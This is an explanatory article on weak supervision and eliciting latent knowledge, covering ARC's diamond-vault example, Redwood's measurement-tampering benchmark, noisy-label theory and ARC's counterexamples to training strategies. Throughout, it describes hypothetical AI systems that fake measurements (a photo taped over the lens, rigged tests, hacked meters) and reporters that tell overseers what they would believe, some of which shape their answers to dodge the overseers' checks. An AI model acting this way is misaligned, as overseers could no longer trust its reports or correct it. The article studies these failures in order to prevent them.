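# Why weak supervision needs assumptions about a model's internals, and which assumptions have been proposed

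## What does it mean to supervise a model that knows more than its supervisor?

In AI safety research, weak supervision means training an AI system on judgements from a person or another system that understands the task less well than the trained system does or could. The judge is the weak supervisor, the imperfect judgements are weak labels, and the system that learns from them is the strong model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that turned language models into chat assistants, is meant to avoid this situation. People rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they rate highly, which works well as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad.

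*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, studies what happens when human raters cannot reliably judge a model's output. Suppose an assistant writes a million lines of very complicated code. A reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run, so her ratings would be partly guesswork. The paper argues that a model able to write the code probably also has some internal grasp of whether it does its job. On that view, the weak supervisor does not need to teach the strong model anything new. With only her own weak labels, she has to draw out what the model already knows, which researchers call elicitation.

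### What a model computes and what it outputs

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for each input. The weights and activations together make up the model's internals.

Ordinary training on labels scores a network only on its outputs. The developer feeds the network an input and computes a loss, a number that grows with the mismatch between the output and the label. An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and the process repeats over many examples. Two networks that give the same outputs on the training inputs therefore have the same loss, even if they compute those outputs in different ways.

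Much of the information in a model's activations never appears in its output. In a talk on this problem, Paul Christiano gives the example of a model that predicts the next frame of a video. To do that well, it may have to infer the positions and velocities of the objects on screen, even though it is never asked for them and never outputs them. A model's latent knowledge is the information it uses in its computation but does not necessarily state. "Knowledge" here means only that the model's prediction depends on the information.

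Language models show the same gap. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog post for lay readers, starts from a language model that is asked what happens when you break a mirror and answers "seven years of bad luck". The model is built to continue text, and texts that open with this question often end with that answer. The post's author had not tried it, but he supposes that the same model would call the belief a superstition if asked about it directly.

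Researchers usually read activations with a probe, a small classifier that is usually linear. They run many inputs through the network without changing it, record the activations at a chosen point, and fit a weighted sum of them that is high for inputs with one label and low for inputs with the other. If the probe then classifies new inputs correctly, the activations contained the information in an easily readable form. But training a probe still requires labels, so looking inside a model does not by itself overcome the weak supervisor's limits.

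Researchers commonly grade a probe, or any other detector that gives each case a score, by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negative cases score 0.6 and 0.1, the positive case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 1 means that every positive case scores higher than every negative one, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score negative cases higher.

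### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is the source of the central example in most later discussion. In this example, an AI system controls the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. The system's main component is a predictor, which takes the current view from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera will show if the system carries out those actions. People judge samples of this footage, another model learns to predict their judgements, and the system searches for action sequences that lead to footage people like.

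Some action sequences are simple enough for a person to follow, but many are too complex, and one of these may swap the diamond for a copy or feed the camera a false picture. In the blog's version, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond to the lens. The footage then shows a diamond on its pedestal, so the human judge approves, and nothing makes the search favor a plan that guards the real diamond.

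Christiano and colleagues do not object to adding more cameras, but a sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat those too, and they dislike relying on ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. They turn instead to the predictor's internal computation. If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after the thief has taken it, then its computation must take the photograph on the lens into account. They therefore propose attaching a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which draws on the same computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on scenes they understand with confidence, such as those in which a much weaker AI operates the vault, and hope that it will still answer well in scenes they do not understand.

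That hope depends on which kind of reporter the training produces. An honest reporter (ARC's term is "direct translator") answers with what the predictor knows. If the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, the honest reporter finds the diamond's coordinates and translates them into "in the vault" or "out of the country". A supervisor simulator (ARC's "human simulator") works out what a person would conclude from seeing the predicted footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

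| What happens | What the camera shows | Honest reporter: is the diamond there? | Supervisor simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it and leaves the camera alone | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photograph to the lens | A diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters agree on the scenes in the upper two rows, which people can label correctly. They differ only in the bottom row, where a human labeller would either abstain or give the wrong answer, and a wrong answer would favour the simulator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the centre's write-up of a contest for solutions, illustrates the same contrast with two worlds that have identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where the camera has been hacked. The supervisor simulator has to give the same answer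 in both.

An honest reporter can still be wrong. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it names the value that is most probable given the model's own beliefs and what it has observed. If a thief fools the predictor as well as the camera, an honest reporter will wrongly say that the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues do not count that as a failure, because they count only cases in which the question is concrete, the model understands it and has the right answer, and the reporter gives a clearly wrong one.

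### Three problems and how they nest

Three research problems grew up around this situation, and their names recur throughout the literature.

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, generalizes the vault problem. The goal is to find a training strategy that gets a model to report what it knows, however training shaped its internals. ARC judges proposals by their worst case, so a proposal fails if anyone can describe a coherent case that defeats it, however unlikely. The worst case here means the least favourable internals consistent with everything the method can observe. ARC chose this standard because it feared that a method that works on today's models might break soon after models overtake people, with little warning and little time to find another.

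Burns and colleagues used a small language model to stand in for a human supervisor and a much larger one to stand in for a future system beyond human ability. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels to estimate its best performance. They called the effect weak-to-strong generalization when the large model outperformed the small model that supervised it. Across 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and a dataset for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the large model regularly outperformed the small one, though it usually did worse than when trained on correct labels.

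Measurement tampering detection is the narrowest of the three. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, Redwood Research, 2023) considers an AI whose success people judge by several measurements, such as a batch of tests on a program. Tampering means making the measurements look good without achieving the outcome, for example by forcing the tests to pass. The paper assumes that developers have a trusted set of cases, simple enough to rule out tampering, and a larger untrusted set where tampering may have occurred. When every measurement looks good, the detector has to separate real positives, where the outcome occurred, from fake positives, where tampering produced the readings. One of the paper's test beds turns ARC's vault into short Python programs. The vault is a list that holds a `Diamond` object, pieces of code play the robber and the protector,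 and three checks measure the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. In one fake positive, the protector's code rigs the shine and description checks, and then the robber's code replaces the diamond with a rock of equal hardness.

Roger and colleagues class tampering detection as a subset of ELK, since an AI that tampers successfully has information that its overseer lacks. It is also a case of weak-to-strong generalization in which the weak supervisor's measurements would be enough to judge the work if nobody interfered with them. This condition rules out innocent mistakes by the supervisor and leaves only those caused by deliberate tampering.

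Weak-to-strong generalization and ELK are more loosely related. Weak-to-strong generalization covers any task, including ones like choosing a chess move, where the model isn't reporting what it knows. The two problems nearly coincide when the task is to answer factual questions, and Burns and colleagues present their setup as a general way to study ELK experimentally. But they grade the student against the truth, while the goal of ELK is to get the model to report its own beliefs. They also report results only for the models they trained, while ARC wants a method that works on every model one might train. A technique could therefore score well on every dataset in the OpenAI paper and still fail ARC's test.

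In a post that accompanied the paper, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, Redwood's researchers said their "best guess" was that measurement tampering detection is the most important and tractable class of ELK problems. A commenter on the post doubted that it is the most important, arguing that for most of the important work people want from very capable systems, nobody can construct measurements robust and redundant enough for the method to apply.

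### The claim that something must be assumed

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the two lead authors of the Redwood paper, published a follow-up, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, on the AI Alignment Forum on 23 December 2023. Writing for the group behind the benchmark, Greenblatt (2023) argues that turning weak supervision into strong supervision takes additional assumptions. Greenblatt concludes that "we wouldn't succeed" if we made no structural assumptions about models' internals and assumed the worst case about how those internals are organised.

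A structural assumption is a claim that a method relies on about how the model's internals, the supervisor's errors or the task are organised. One proposed assumption is that a model represents what is true more prominently than what its supervisor would say. Another is that tampering with the measurements leaves traces, both in failed attempts and in the way the measurements come to agree. Greenblatt and his colleagues trust the second assumption more, because a model pretrained on human writing may well represent human opinion more prominently than truth.

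The claim is conditional and concerns guarantees, so it does not predict that weak labels will fail on any particular model. The OpenAI experiments are not a counterexample, because the networks in them may have had helpful internals. The post does not prove the claim, which appears in a single sentence leading up to the question of which structure to assume.

ARC had reached a similar view two years earlier. After trying several ways to collect better labels, Christiano and colleagues concluded that training also needs a regularizer or an inductive bias, which is a penalty or built-in tendency that favours the honest reporter over a rival with the same loss. Their view was more hopeful than Greenblatt's sentence, since they still sought a version that would hold up in the worst case. Part of the disagreement arises because ARC's worst case already assumes a model that understands the question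 and has the answer. In 2026 Friedl and colleagues proved a related impossibility result for training strategies that rely on behaviour alone.

Other readers accept the logic but question the emphasis. One reviewer of the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the report found it strange to discard a proposal over a single counterexample, and would have ranked proposals by how much each lowers the chance of disaster. The complaint is reasonable, because if trained networks are far from the worst case, the claim can be true and still matter little in practice. In the discussion under Greenblatt's post, even a defender of the research concedes that training a model on data people understand and then simply asking it might work for quite powerful systems.

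It might also fail, and failure would be hard to notice when people judge a system by its results because they cannot follow its work. The same discussion raises the possibility of a successor to AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, that learns by trial and reward to design useful proteins, with no human able to say why a given design works. Roger and colleagues mention an AI that runs a power plant. It could generate electricity, buy electricity and sell it on, or hack the meters. An operator who rewards it for good meter readings reinforces all three, and she cannot tell from the readings which one she is rewarding.

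## Why can labels from a weaker supervisor not settle what a model should report?

The power-plant operator's difficulty is an example of a general argument. The argument requires only two possible situations that give a method the same evidence but differ in the true answer to some question.

### Two worlds with the same evidence

Let *W* be the set of worlds that a developer cannot rule out. For each world *w* in *W*, the evidence *E(w)* is everything the method *M* receives, such as the questions and the labels, and *T(w, q)* is the true answer to question *q*. The method is a function that takes evidence and a question and returns an answer, *M(E(w), q)*.

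Suppose *W* contains two worlds, *w₁* and *w₂*, with the same evidence *e*, and the true answer to *q* is "yes" in *w₁* and "no" in *w₂*. The method's inputs, *e* and *q*, are the same in both worlds, so it returns the same answer, *M(e, q)*, and that answer is wrong in one of them.

Answering at random does not avoid this problem. If the method answers "yes" with probability *p*, it errs with probability 1 − *p* in *w₁* and with probability *p* in *w₂*. These probabilities sum to 1, so the method errs at least half the time in at least one of the two worlds. More computing power does not help, and more labels help only if they would differ between the two worlds.

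An assumption removes worlds from *W*. A developer who excludes *w₂* can answer "yes" and be right in every remaining world. The evidence is identical in both worlds, so it cannot justify excluding one. The justification has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how supervisors make mistakes or how training shapes networks. A developer can also add the model's weights and activations to the evidence. The argument then needs two worlds that match in those as well, and ARC's counterexamples describe internals for which examining them still fails.

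Ordinary learning from examples also rests on assumptions, but it works in practice because the developer can check them. Someone who trains a classifier on labelled photographs of cats and dogs might have had in mind a different distinction that happens to coincide with cats and dogs on those photographs. The developer can test whether the classifier learned the intended distinction by labelling some new photographs and comparing. A weak supervisor cannot run this check on the questions she cares about most, because she cannot label them.

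A developer should also take some of the rival rules more seriously than others. Christiano and colleagues set aside contrived reporters, such as one that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana", because they expect realistic regularization to exclude them. They do take the supervisor simulator seriously. The supervisor's judgement produced the labels, so a rule that copies it is in one sense the correct account of them.

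### Ten thousand questions

Suppose a developer trains a reporter on 10,000 yes-or-no questions about the vault, and the predictor has the right answer to every one. The supervisor correctly labels the 9,000 easy questions but mislabels 300 of the 1,000 hard ones. In those 300 scenes a photograph covers the lens, and she answers "yes, the diamond is there" because she cannot tell that she is looking at a photograph.

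The honest reporter matches 9,000 labels on the easy questions and 700 on the hard ones, 9,700 in total. The supervisor simulator matches all 10,000, so training on the full set favours the simulator. Because the developer has only the labels to go by, they would see accuracy rise from 97% to 100% as the reporter stopped being honest.

She could throw out the hard questions and train only on the easy ones. Both reporters then match all 9,000 labels and have the same loss. Factors other than the labels, such as the network's design, its starting weights or a penalty she adds, determine which one she gets.

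Christiano and colleagues studied the tie and set labelling errors aside. They thought that careful labelling could plausibly remove every error from the training set, and that a method able to find the honest reporter reliably without errors would probably tolerate a few. How many it could tolerate depends on how strongly it prefers honesty, and the example allows a rough estimate. Reconstructing all 10,000 labels from the honest reporter's answers takes about 1,940 extra bits of information, to specify where the 300 exceptions are. Reconstructing them from the simulator's answers takes none. If training chose the reporter with the smallest total of rule length and extra bits, it would choose the honest one only if its rule were at least 1,940 bits shorter than the simulator's. With a million questions at the same rates, the rule would have to be about 194,000 bits shorter. So collecting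 more labels of the same kind makes it harder for training to select the honest reporter.

### The same error rate with random mistakes

A supervisor who sees everything but mislabels 3% of questions at random also produces about 300 wrong labels in 10,000, and the honest reporter again matches about 9,700. But no rule can predict where these errors fall. If a reporter departs from the truth on 100 questions, it would match only 3 of their labels on average, while the honest reporter would match 97. The truth is therefore the best fit. A reporter could reproduce the 300 errors only by storing a list of them, which would take about as many bits as it saves in encoding the labels.

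A supervisor can make all her mistakes on hard questions and still be more likely than not to label each question correctly. For example, she might label every easy question correctly and have an independent 30% chance of error on each hard one, which would also produce about 300 mistakes.

| How about 300 errors arise | Labels the honest reporter matches | Rule that fits the labels best |
|---|---|---|
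| A 3% chance of a slip on every question | About 9,700 | The truth |
| A 30% chance of a slip on each hard question | About 9,700 | The truth |
| The wrong label whenever a photograph covers the lens | 9,700 | What the supervisor believes |

The overall error rate is the same in all three rows, so a developer cannot use it to work out which situation she is in. The important difference is whether the questions include a recognisable group whose labels are wrong more often than right.

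### When noisy labels identify the truth

Statisticians and computer scientists have studied learning from noisy labels since the 1980s. In the simplest model, every label has the same chance of being flipped. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) explains that a learner can then find the best classifier from noisy labels alone, even without knowing the error rate. In a richer model, the chance of a flip depends on the true answer, so a supervisor might miss real thefts more often than she raises false alarms. Learning is still possible if the developer knows the two error rates or can estimate them from questions whose true answer is certain.

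If the supervisor's error rates are unknown, her labels may not determine the best answer, even when her errors depend only on the true answer and not on the question. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that such labels determine the best classifier only when there are two possible answers and both are equally common. For example, suppose the true answer is "yes" for 30% of all questions, and the supervisor labels 30% of all questions "yes" and 45% of one recognisable type "yes". If she never errs, the true answer for that type is "yes" 45% of the time, so the best guess is "no". But if she mislabels 35% of the true "yes" cases and 15% of the true "no" cases, the same labels mean that the true answer for that type is "yes" 60% of the time, so the best guess is "yes".

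That ambiguity arises because what the classifier can observe leaves the truth uncertain. Questions such as where the diamond is have a definite answer, and for these *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) proves a simpler condition. The classifier that best fits the noisy labels is also the best classifier for the truth if and only if, on every question, the true label is more likely than any single wrong label. With ten possible answers, this can hold even when nearly 90% of the labels are wrong, provided that the errors are spread evenly over the other nine answers.

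Label noise can therefore depend on the question without preventing a model from learning the right answers. Annotators mislabel blurred photographs more often than sharp ones, but blur need not push them towards one particular wrong answer. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) covers the case in which the chance of a flipped label varies from question to question but is the same for a true "yes" and a true "no". In that case, minimising error on the noisy labels leads to the right classifier, given enough data.

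Labels from a weaker supervisor can fail to determine the true answers when her errors depend on both the question and its true answer. Im and Grigas prove this by constructing two possible worlds with three types of question. Two types have certain answers and receive the same labels in both worlds. The third type differs between the worlds, as in the version of the construction that allows the two flip rates (the rates of mislabeling true "yes" and true "no" cases) to add up to one half. In one world, the truth is "yes" two thirds of the time, and the supervisor mislabels a quarter of the true "yes" cases. In the other, it is "yes" one third of the time, and she mislabels a quarter of the true "no" cases. Both worlds yield "yes" labels exactly half the time, so no number of labels can distinguish them. Any method's expected error must exceed the best achievable by at least 1/32, or about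 3%, in one of these worlds. Im and Grigas conclude that a learner needs either some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

Zhu and colleagues show that if the labels for yes-or-no questions are weak or misleading on a given share of the questions, no rule that learns from labels alone can guarantee an extra error below half that share. In the vault example the share is 3%, so the minimum is 1.5%, or 150 questions in 10,000. A learner who trusts the labels gets all 300 misleading questions wrong. If she knew which 300 they were, she could toss a coin on each and get 150 wrong on average. If she also knew that those labels were always wrong, she could reverse them and make no errors, but she could not learn this from the labels alone.

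### How real annotators err

These are worst-case results, and real annotators' errors can be much less harmful to learning. Zhu and colleagues studied a set of photographs that human annotators had sorted into ten classes. In the noisiest version of the set, 40% of the labels are wrong, but they estimated that a wrong label was more likely than the right one on at most about 4% of the images. A simple linear classifier, trained on those labels as if they were correct, reached 95.7% accuracy.

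This result has limited bearing on weak supervision for two reasons. The annotators could see the whole photograph, whereas the vault's supervisor lacks the information that decides the answer. Zhu and colleagues also estimated the 4% by comparing a classifier trained on the noisy labels with one trained on correct labels, and a weak supervisor does not have correct labels.

The linear classifier also used features from a large image model trained without any labels, and those features already separated the ten classes well. A network trained from scratch on the same kind of noisy labels had enough capacity to memorise the mistakes, and its accuracy fell as the noise rose. The linear classifier's success therefore depended partly on the image model's internal structure, which let a simple rule on its features express the true classes.

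### Assumptions about the supervisor

All the conditions under which labels identify the truth restrict how the supervisor errs. A developer who relies on one of them replaces an assumption about the model with one about the supervisor. The premise of *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, that the measurements suffice when nobody tampers with them, is partly an assumption about the supervisor. Theorems about students that outperform their teachers also need conditions on the teacher's errors or on what the student learns easily.

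Such an assumption can be reasonable, and a developer can sometimes make it more reasonable by changing how she collects labels. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) finds that several labels per question can identify the truth where one cannot. With *C* possible answers, 2*C* − 1 labels are required, so three suffice for a yes-or-no question. But this result assumes that one annotator's mistake does not make another's more likely. Three judges who watch the same doctored footage will make the same mistake, so their labels give no more information than a single label.

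Another approach is to model the supervisor's mistakes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents what a person believes about an AI's behaviour as a list of features, each with a strength, and interprets her feedback in the light of those beliefs. In the vault example, her approval of the covered-lens scenes would count as approval of a safe diamond, because that is what she believed she was looking at. The system would then learn from her ratings that she wants the diamond safe, not that a photograph is just as good.

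The paper's theory recovers what the person values only up to an ambiguity, whose size depends on the model of her beliefs. Even with a perfect belief model, if the person's answer depends only on the footage, knowing exactly how she reaches it reveals nothing about what is behind the photograph. The developer learns that she should discard those 300 labels, but not what should replace them.

### Growing outwards from the easy questions

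A cautious developer might keep only the labels she trusts and try to extend them a little at a time. One response to ARC's report examined whether a method could be guaranteed to do this. The problem is called automated ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of concepts a person or model uses to describe the world. The method receives a question, a predictor and correct labels for a limited set of easy cases. It must find a reporter that never answers "yes" when the truth is "no" and that correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

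These requirements are stronger than they look, because a developer could apply the method repeatedly. Every new "yes" is guaranteed correct, so she can add it to the easy set and run the method again. If she can always find a predictor that computes something useful for the next step, the process stops only when it has covered every case, and a few labels on simple scenes would determine the correct answer for every scene anyone could describe, however strange.

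The response expresses doubt about this, because applying a concept to a strange case often depends on what people care about. Suppose a machine turns the diamond into its exact mirror image. The owner would still say that her diamond is in the vault. If a surgical robot did the same to a dog, every organ might look healthy, but the dog could no longer digest any food on Earth and would starve. Labels on ordinary diamonds and dogs do not contain that difference, so a method that handled both cases correctly would need information from elsewhere. The response conjectures that no method can offer both guarantees from a finite easy set, but does not prove this formally.

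Critics point out that repeating the process adds no information, so any case it reaches was already implied by the original labels together with the method's assumptions. They also point out that a method could solve new cases forever without ever solving a difficult one. For example, if the question is whether an essay is about astrology, and the easy set is essays of up to 100,000 characters, a method could handle longer essays by deleting one blank space from the end in each round.

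The guarantee also weakens over repeated rounds. If each round has a 99% chance of being safe and the rounds fail independently, the chance that 100 rounds are all safe is about 37%.

One critic suggested replacing the whole construction with the two-worlds argument. If two settings have the same easy labels but different correct answers in some further case, a method that must never wrongly answer "yes" cannot answer "yes" in that case. This argument reaches the same conclusion more cleanly, and it allows the method to decline to answer, which the original argument treated as a failure.

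### What abstaining costs

The two-worlds argument does not apply to a method that may answer "don't know", because the argument shows only that every definite answer is wrong in at least one of the worlds. The safe policy is to answer a question only when the answer is the same in every world that fits the evidence.

In the example, suppose the developer trains only on the 9,000 easy questions and considers two candidates, the honest reporter and the simulator. They agree on 9,700 of the 10,000 questions and disagree on the 300 covered-lens scenes. A method that answers only when they agree gives 9,700 correct answers and 300 refusals.

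That result depends on the list of candidates. If the developer admits every rule that fits the easy labels, including the "banana" rule and its relatives, the candidates disagree on every question outside the easy set, so the method never answers a hard one. If instead all her candidates are simulators that rely on the camera, they agree that the diamond is safe in the covered-lens scenes, and the method gives 300 wrong answers instead of abstaining. So abstention still requires assuming that the list is short enough to allow agreement and includes at least one honest reporter, though this is a weaker assumption than that training will produce the honest reporter.

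Christiano and colleagues recommend a practical version of this for a developer who has to act before the problem is solved. She would train many different reporters and treat a plan as suspect if even one reports tampering. They warn that this stops working once training rewards any reporter for raising alarms or for being different, because alarms would then no longer be evidence of tampering.

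How much the developer loses by abstaining depends on how she uses the answers. If she cannot produce a useful list of candidates and refuses every hard question, she gives up all 1,000, including the 700 that the supervisor judged correctly. The share of hard questions will also tend to grow as she gives the system more complicated work, and that work is the reason for using a strong model.

If the developer uses the answers to choose a plan, however, the loss may be much smaller. A planner needs only one good plan that the reporter clearly approves, and it can avoid mirror-image diamonds and other cases on which nobody has a settled answer. The developer loses the difference between the best plan overall and the best plan that the method approves. That difference is small if a stronger lock will stop the thieves, and large if only a plan that nobody understands will stop them. Christiano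 and colleagues worry about the second possibility, because if plans that nobody understands work much better, someone may deploy a system that uses them despite the risk.

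## Why does looking inside the model not help if its internals could be anything?

A developer who cannot label the hard scenes can still examine the predictor's activations. But the honest reporter and the supervisor simulator can both read those activations, and her labels do not distinguish between them. She therefore needs a way to tell them apart by how they work.

### The builder and the breaker

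Christiano and colleagues use a game with two roles to look for a training strategy that produces an honest reporter. The builder proposes a strategy, and the breaker responds with a test case, which describes how the predictor and the people who train it might reason. The builder says what an honest reporter would do in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy might produce instead. The builder can then ask for more detail and try to show that the test case contradicts itself or that the strategy would produce the honest reporter. If the builder succeeds, the breaker has to find another test case. Otherwise, the builder has to find another strategy.

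The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judges proposals by their worst case, so the breaker's test case need not be likely. When ARC opened its contest for solutions, it warned entrants about a very general move, in which the breaker supposes that training produces whatever reporter gets the lowest loss. The entrant then has to explain why training would not produce that reporter, or why the strategy works even if it does.

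For example, the builder might suggest that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results herself, since she knows what she did. Suppose a person could find a hundred software flaws in the camera, and the operator exploits one that an observer doesn't think of. A reporter that copies the observer then gets the scene wrong. The breaker replies with a reporter that checks all hundred flaws, as a tireless observer would. It matches the operator's labels but still misses an attack that relies on physics no person knows.

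### Two Bayes nets with different concepts

The breaker has to say how the predictor reasons in order to describe a bad reporter in detail. Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the values of the variables whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the matching entries from every table gives the probability of a complete state of the world. Inference means fixing the observed variables and calculating the probabilities of the others.

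Suppose a guard's Bayes net has three variables: whether a thief takes the diamond, whether a photograph covers the lens, and what the camera shows. She thinks a theft has a 10% chance, thieves cover the lens in 1% of thefts, and nobody else ever covers it. The camera shows a diamond. The probability that the diamond is safe and appears on camera is 0.9, and the probability that a thief took it and covered the lens is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. She concludes that the diamond is safe with probability 0.9/0.901, or about 99.9%.

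A predictor with a richer net might also have variables for the thief's plan and infer the photograph from them. It predicts the same footage but gives theft a high probability. The honest reporter reads the theft from the predictor's variables. The supervisor simulator uses only the footage and the actions, repeats the guard's inference, and answers that the diamond is almost certainly safe.

In this small example both nets have a variable for theft. In ARC's test case, the two nets may share only the footage and the actions. The predictor might track particles, or patterns people have no words for, while people think about diamonds and thieves. The people's net already includes everything they could learn with the help of AI assistants, within a limit on computing power. Christiano and colleagues impose this limit because explaining a subject may take much more computing power than predicting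 it. For example, they suggest that training an AI to explain why a protein folds as it does may take far more than training one only to predict its shape.

The Alignment Research Center summarised the resulting counterexamples as nine features that a difficult case can have. Features 7 to 9 concern tampering that people cannot detect. The first six concern the two nets:

| Feature | What the test case allows | Strategy it defeats |
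|---|---|---|
| 1 | The translation between the two sets of concepts can be extremely complicated | Prefer simple reporters |
| 2 | The people's net can be far simpler than the predictor's | Prefer simple reporters |
| 3 | The predictor's net can be enormous, and a single human concept can depend on a fixed share of it | Prefer fast reporters |
| 4 | Inference in the people's net can be cheap and still answer the training questions as well as an honest reporter | Prefer fast reporters |
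| 5 | The predictor can determine what people will believe before it determines what is true | Penalise reading late parts of the computation |
| 6 | The predictor's enormous net can have a short description, shorter than that of the people's net | Reward reporters that help to compress the predictor |

### Preferring simple reporters

A supervisor simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. An honest reporter only has to encode how the predictor represents each human concept, and a reporter that answers questions about diamonds only needs the concept of a diamond. So the developer might penalize complexity, for example with weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, and hope that the honest reporter is simpler than the simulator.

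Christiano and colleagues reply that the simulator's length depends only on the people's net, while the honest reporter's length can grow with the predictor. They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that change by fixed rules based on how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks every cell. People in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and explain the counts with a few kinds of object, such as one of size 5 that drifts diagonally.

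To say whether a drifting object is at a certain place, the honest reporter needs the object's exact pattern of cells. A pattern of five cells is easy to describe, but an irregular pattern of a million cells would take about a million bits. The rule that people use ("it drifts diagonally") would be hardly any longer for the large object than for the small one. Beyond some size, the simulator is therefore simpler than the honest reporter.

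This penalty could therefore pass every test on small predictors and stop working on larger ones. Nobody knows whether this would happen, or at what size. Christiano and colleagues admit that their version with ever deeper layers of physics is unrealistic, since the physical world has finite complexity and the layers must end somewhere, but they expect other mismatches of concepts to have the same effect.

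### Preferring fast reporters

The simulator also has to run inference in the people's net for every question, while the honest reporter can look up what the predictor has already computed. A developer might therefore penalise computing time.

Features 3 and 4 describe a case in which this fails. Suppose the predictor's net has 10 trillion variables and an honest answer depends on 1% of them, so the honest reporter has to read 100 billion values. If the simulator can do its inference in 10 billion steps, it needs a tenth as much computation, and a larger predictor widens the gap.

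The weak point of this counterexample is its assumption that the simulator's inference takes little computation. Some inferences take an extreme amount, such as recovering a message's text from its encrypted form. Adding such questions to the training data is not enough, because the predictor may not know the answers either, and then the honest reporter fails along with the simulator. The developer needs questions that are hard to answer from the footage and easy to answer from the predictor's variables. Under feature 4, a person asking questions cannot think of any, but the designer of the training method might still find a trick that produces them. Christiano and colleagues say that this counterexample leaves much more hope than the ones before it.

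### Penalising reliance on what people will believe

People's beliefs depend on the finished footage, which the predictor computes last. So a developer could penalize each reporter for all the computation the predictor did to produce the activations that the reporter reads. The penalty would also count the reporter's own computation, since otherwise a reporter could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work without penalty.

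Suppose a robber steals the diamond and puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips much later. The honest reporter can say the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether people will see the rip, so it gets a larger penalty.

The breaker's reply uses feature 5. This time the robber first rigs the camera so that it always shows a safe diamond, and will only steal the diamond if nobody can find out. At that point the theft is still uncertain, but it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter could answer "yes" as soon as it establishes that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. It can stop earlier than the honest reporter, so the penalty favours it if the shortcut ever saves time in training. It then answers "yes" in exactly the scenes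 the developer is worried about.

This bad reporter still has to recognise when the diamond really is safe, so it contains some of the honest translation. Christiano and colleagues hope that better penalties could force every bad reporter to contain it, and that people could then extract it and discard the shortcuts. They put the chance of making the penalties strong enough at less than 50%.

### Rewarding reporters that help to compress the predictor

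An honest reporter translates the internals of one particular predictor. If it detects a diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, it will give nonsense when attached to a predictor that uses those variables for something else. The simulator reads only the footage and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents them in the same way.

Knowing that a predictor fits a given honest reporter therefore narrows down which predictor it is. A reply in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's contest post gives an example. If a predictor takes 1,000 bits to describe and only eight predictors fit the reporter, three more bits are enough to identify the right one, so the reporter shortens the predictor's description by 997 bits. The developer can then choose the reporter that minimizes the sum of its own length and the length of the predictor's remaining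 description.

For example, suppose the simulator takes 1 million bits to describe, the honest reporter 5 million and the predictor 10 million. A plain length penalty would favour the simulator. Under the new rule, the simulator's total is about 11 million, because it barely helps describe the predictor. If every bit of the honest reporter helps, its total is 5 million plus 5 million for the rest of the predictor, so it has the lower total. The breaker could attach a memorised copy of the predictor to the simulator, so that the simulator works only with that predictor. This moves 10 million bits from one part of the total to the other, so it doesn't lower the total.

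Under feature 6, however, the predictor might take only 100,000 bits to describe. The simulator's total is then 1.1 million bits, while the honest reporter alone takes 5 million. A predictor can be enormous but short to describe if the same few rules apply everywhere, as they do in the Game of Life. But a useful predictor also has to include information about how the world starts out, including a great deal about the people in it, and this may take a long description. Christiano and colleagues do not think this makes the method work, though they say the question is not completely settled.

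### Checking many scenes, and editing the predictor's state

The developer could also compare a reporter's answers across many scenes. Suppose some plans include an odd memory operation. The predictor expects the operation to corrupt the camera in 49% of these scenes and the vault to stop the thief in 1%, so the footage looks fine about half the time. People notice the operation but don't know what it does, and they give each outcome a 1% chance. The simulator therefore gives the two explanations equal probability when the footage looks fine. Overall, it reports tampering in about 25% of the scenes and a successful defence in about 25%, and almost never both. The honest reporter gives 49% and 1%, and the two outcomes do not exclude each other in this way.

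A developer could penalise the suspicious pattern in the simulator's answers. Christiano and colleagues respond that a reporter could work out which patterns people will check for and adjust its answers to avoid them, though they say this argument is far from conclusive.

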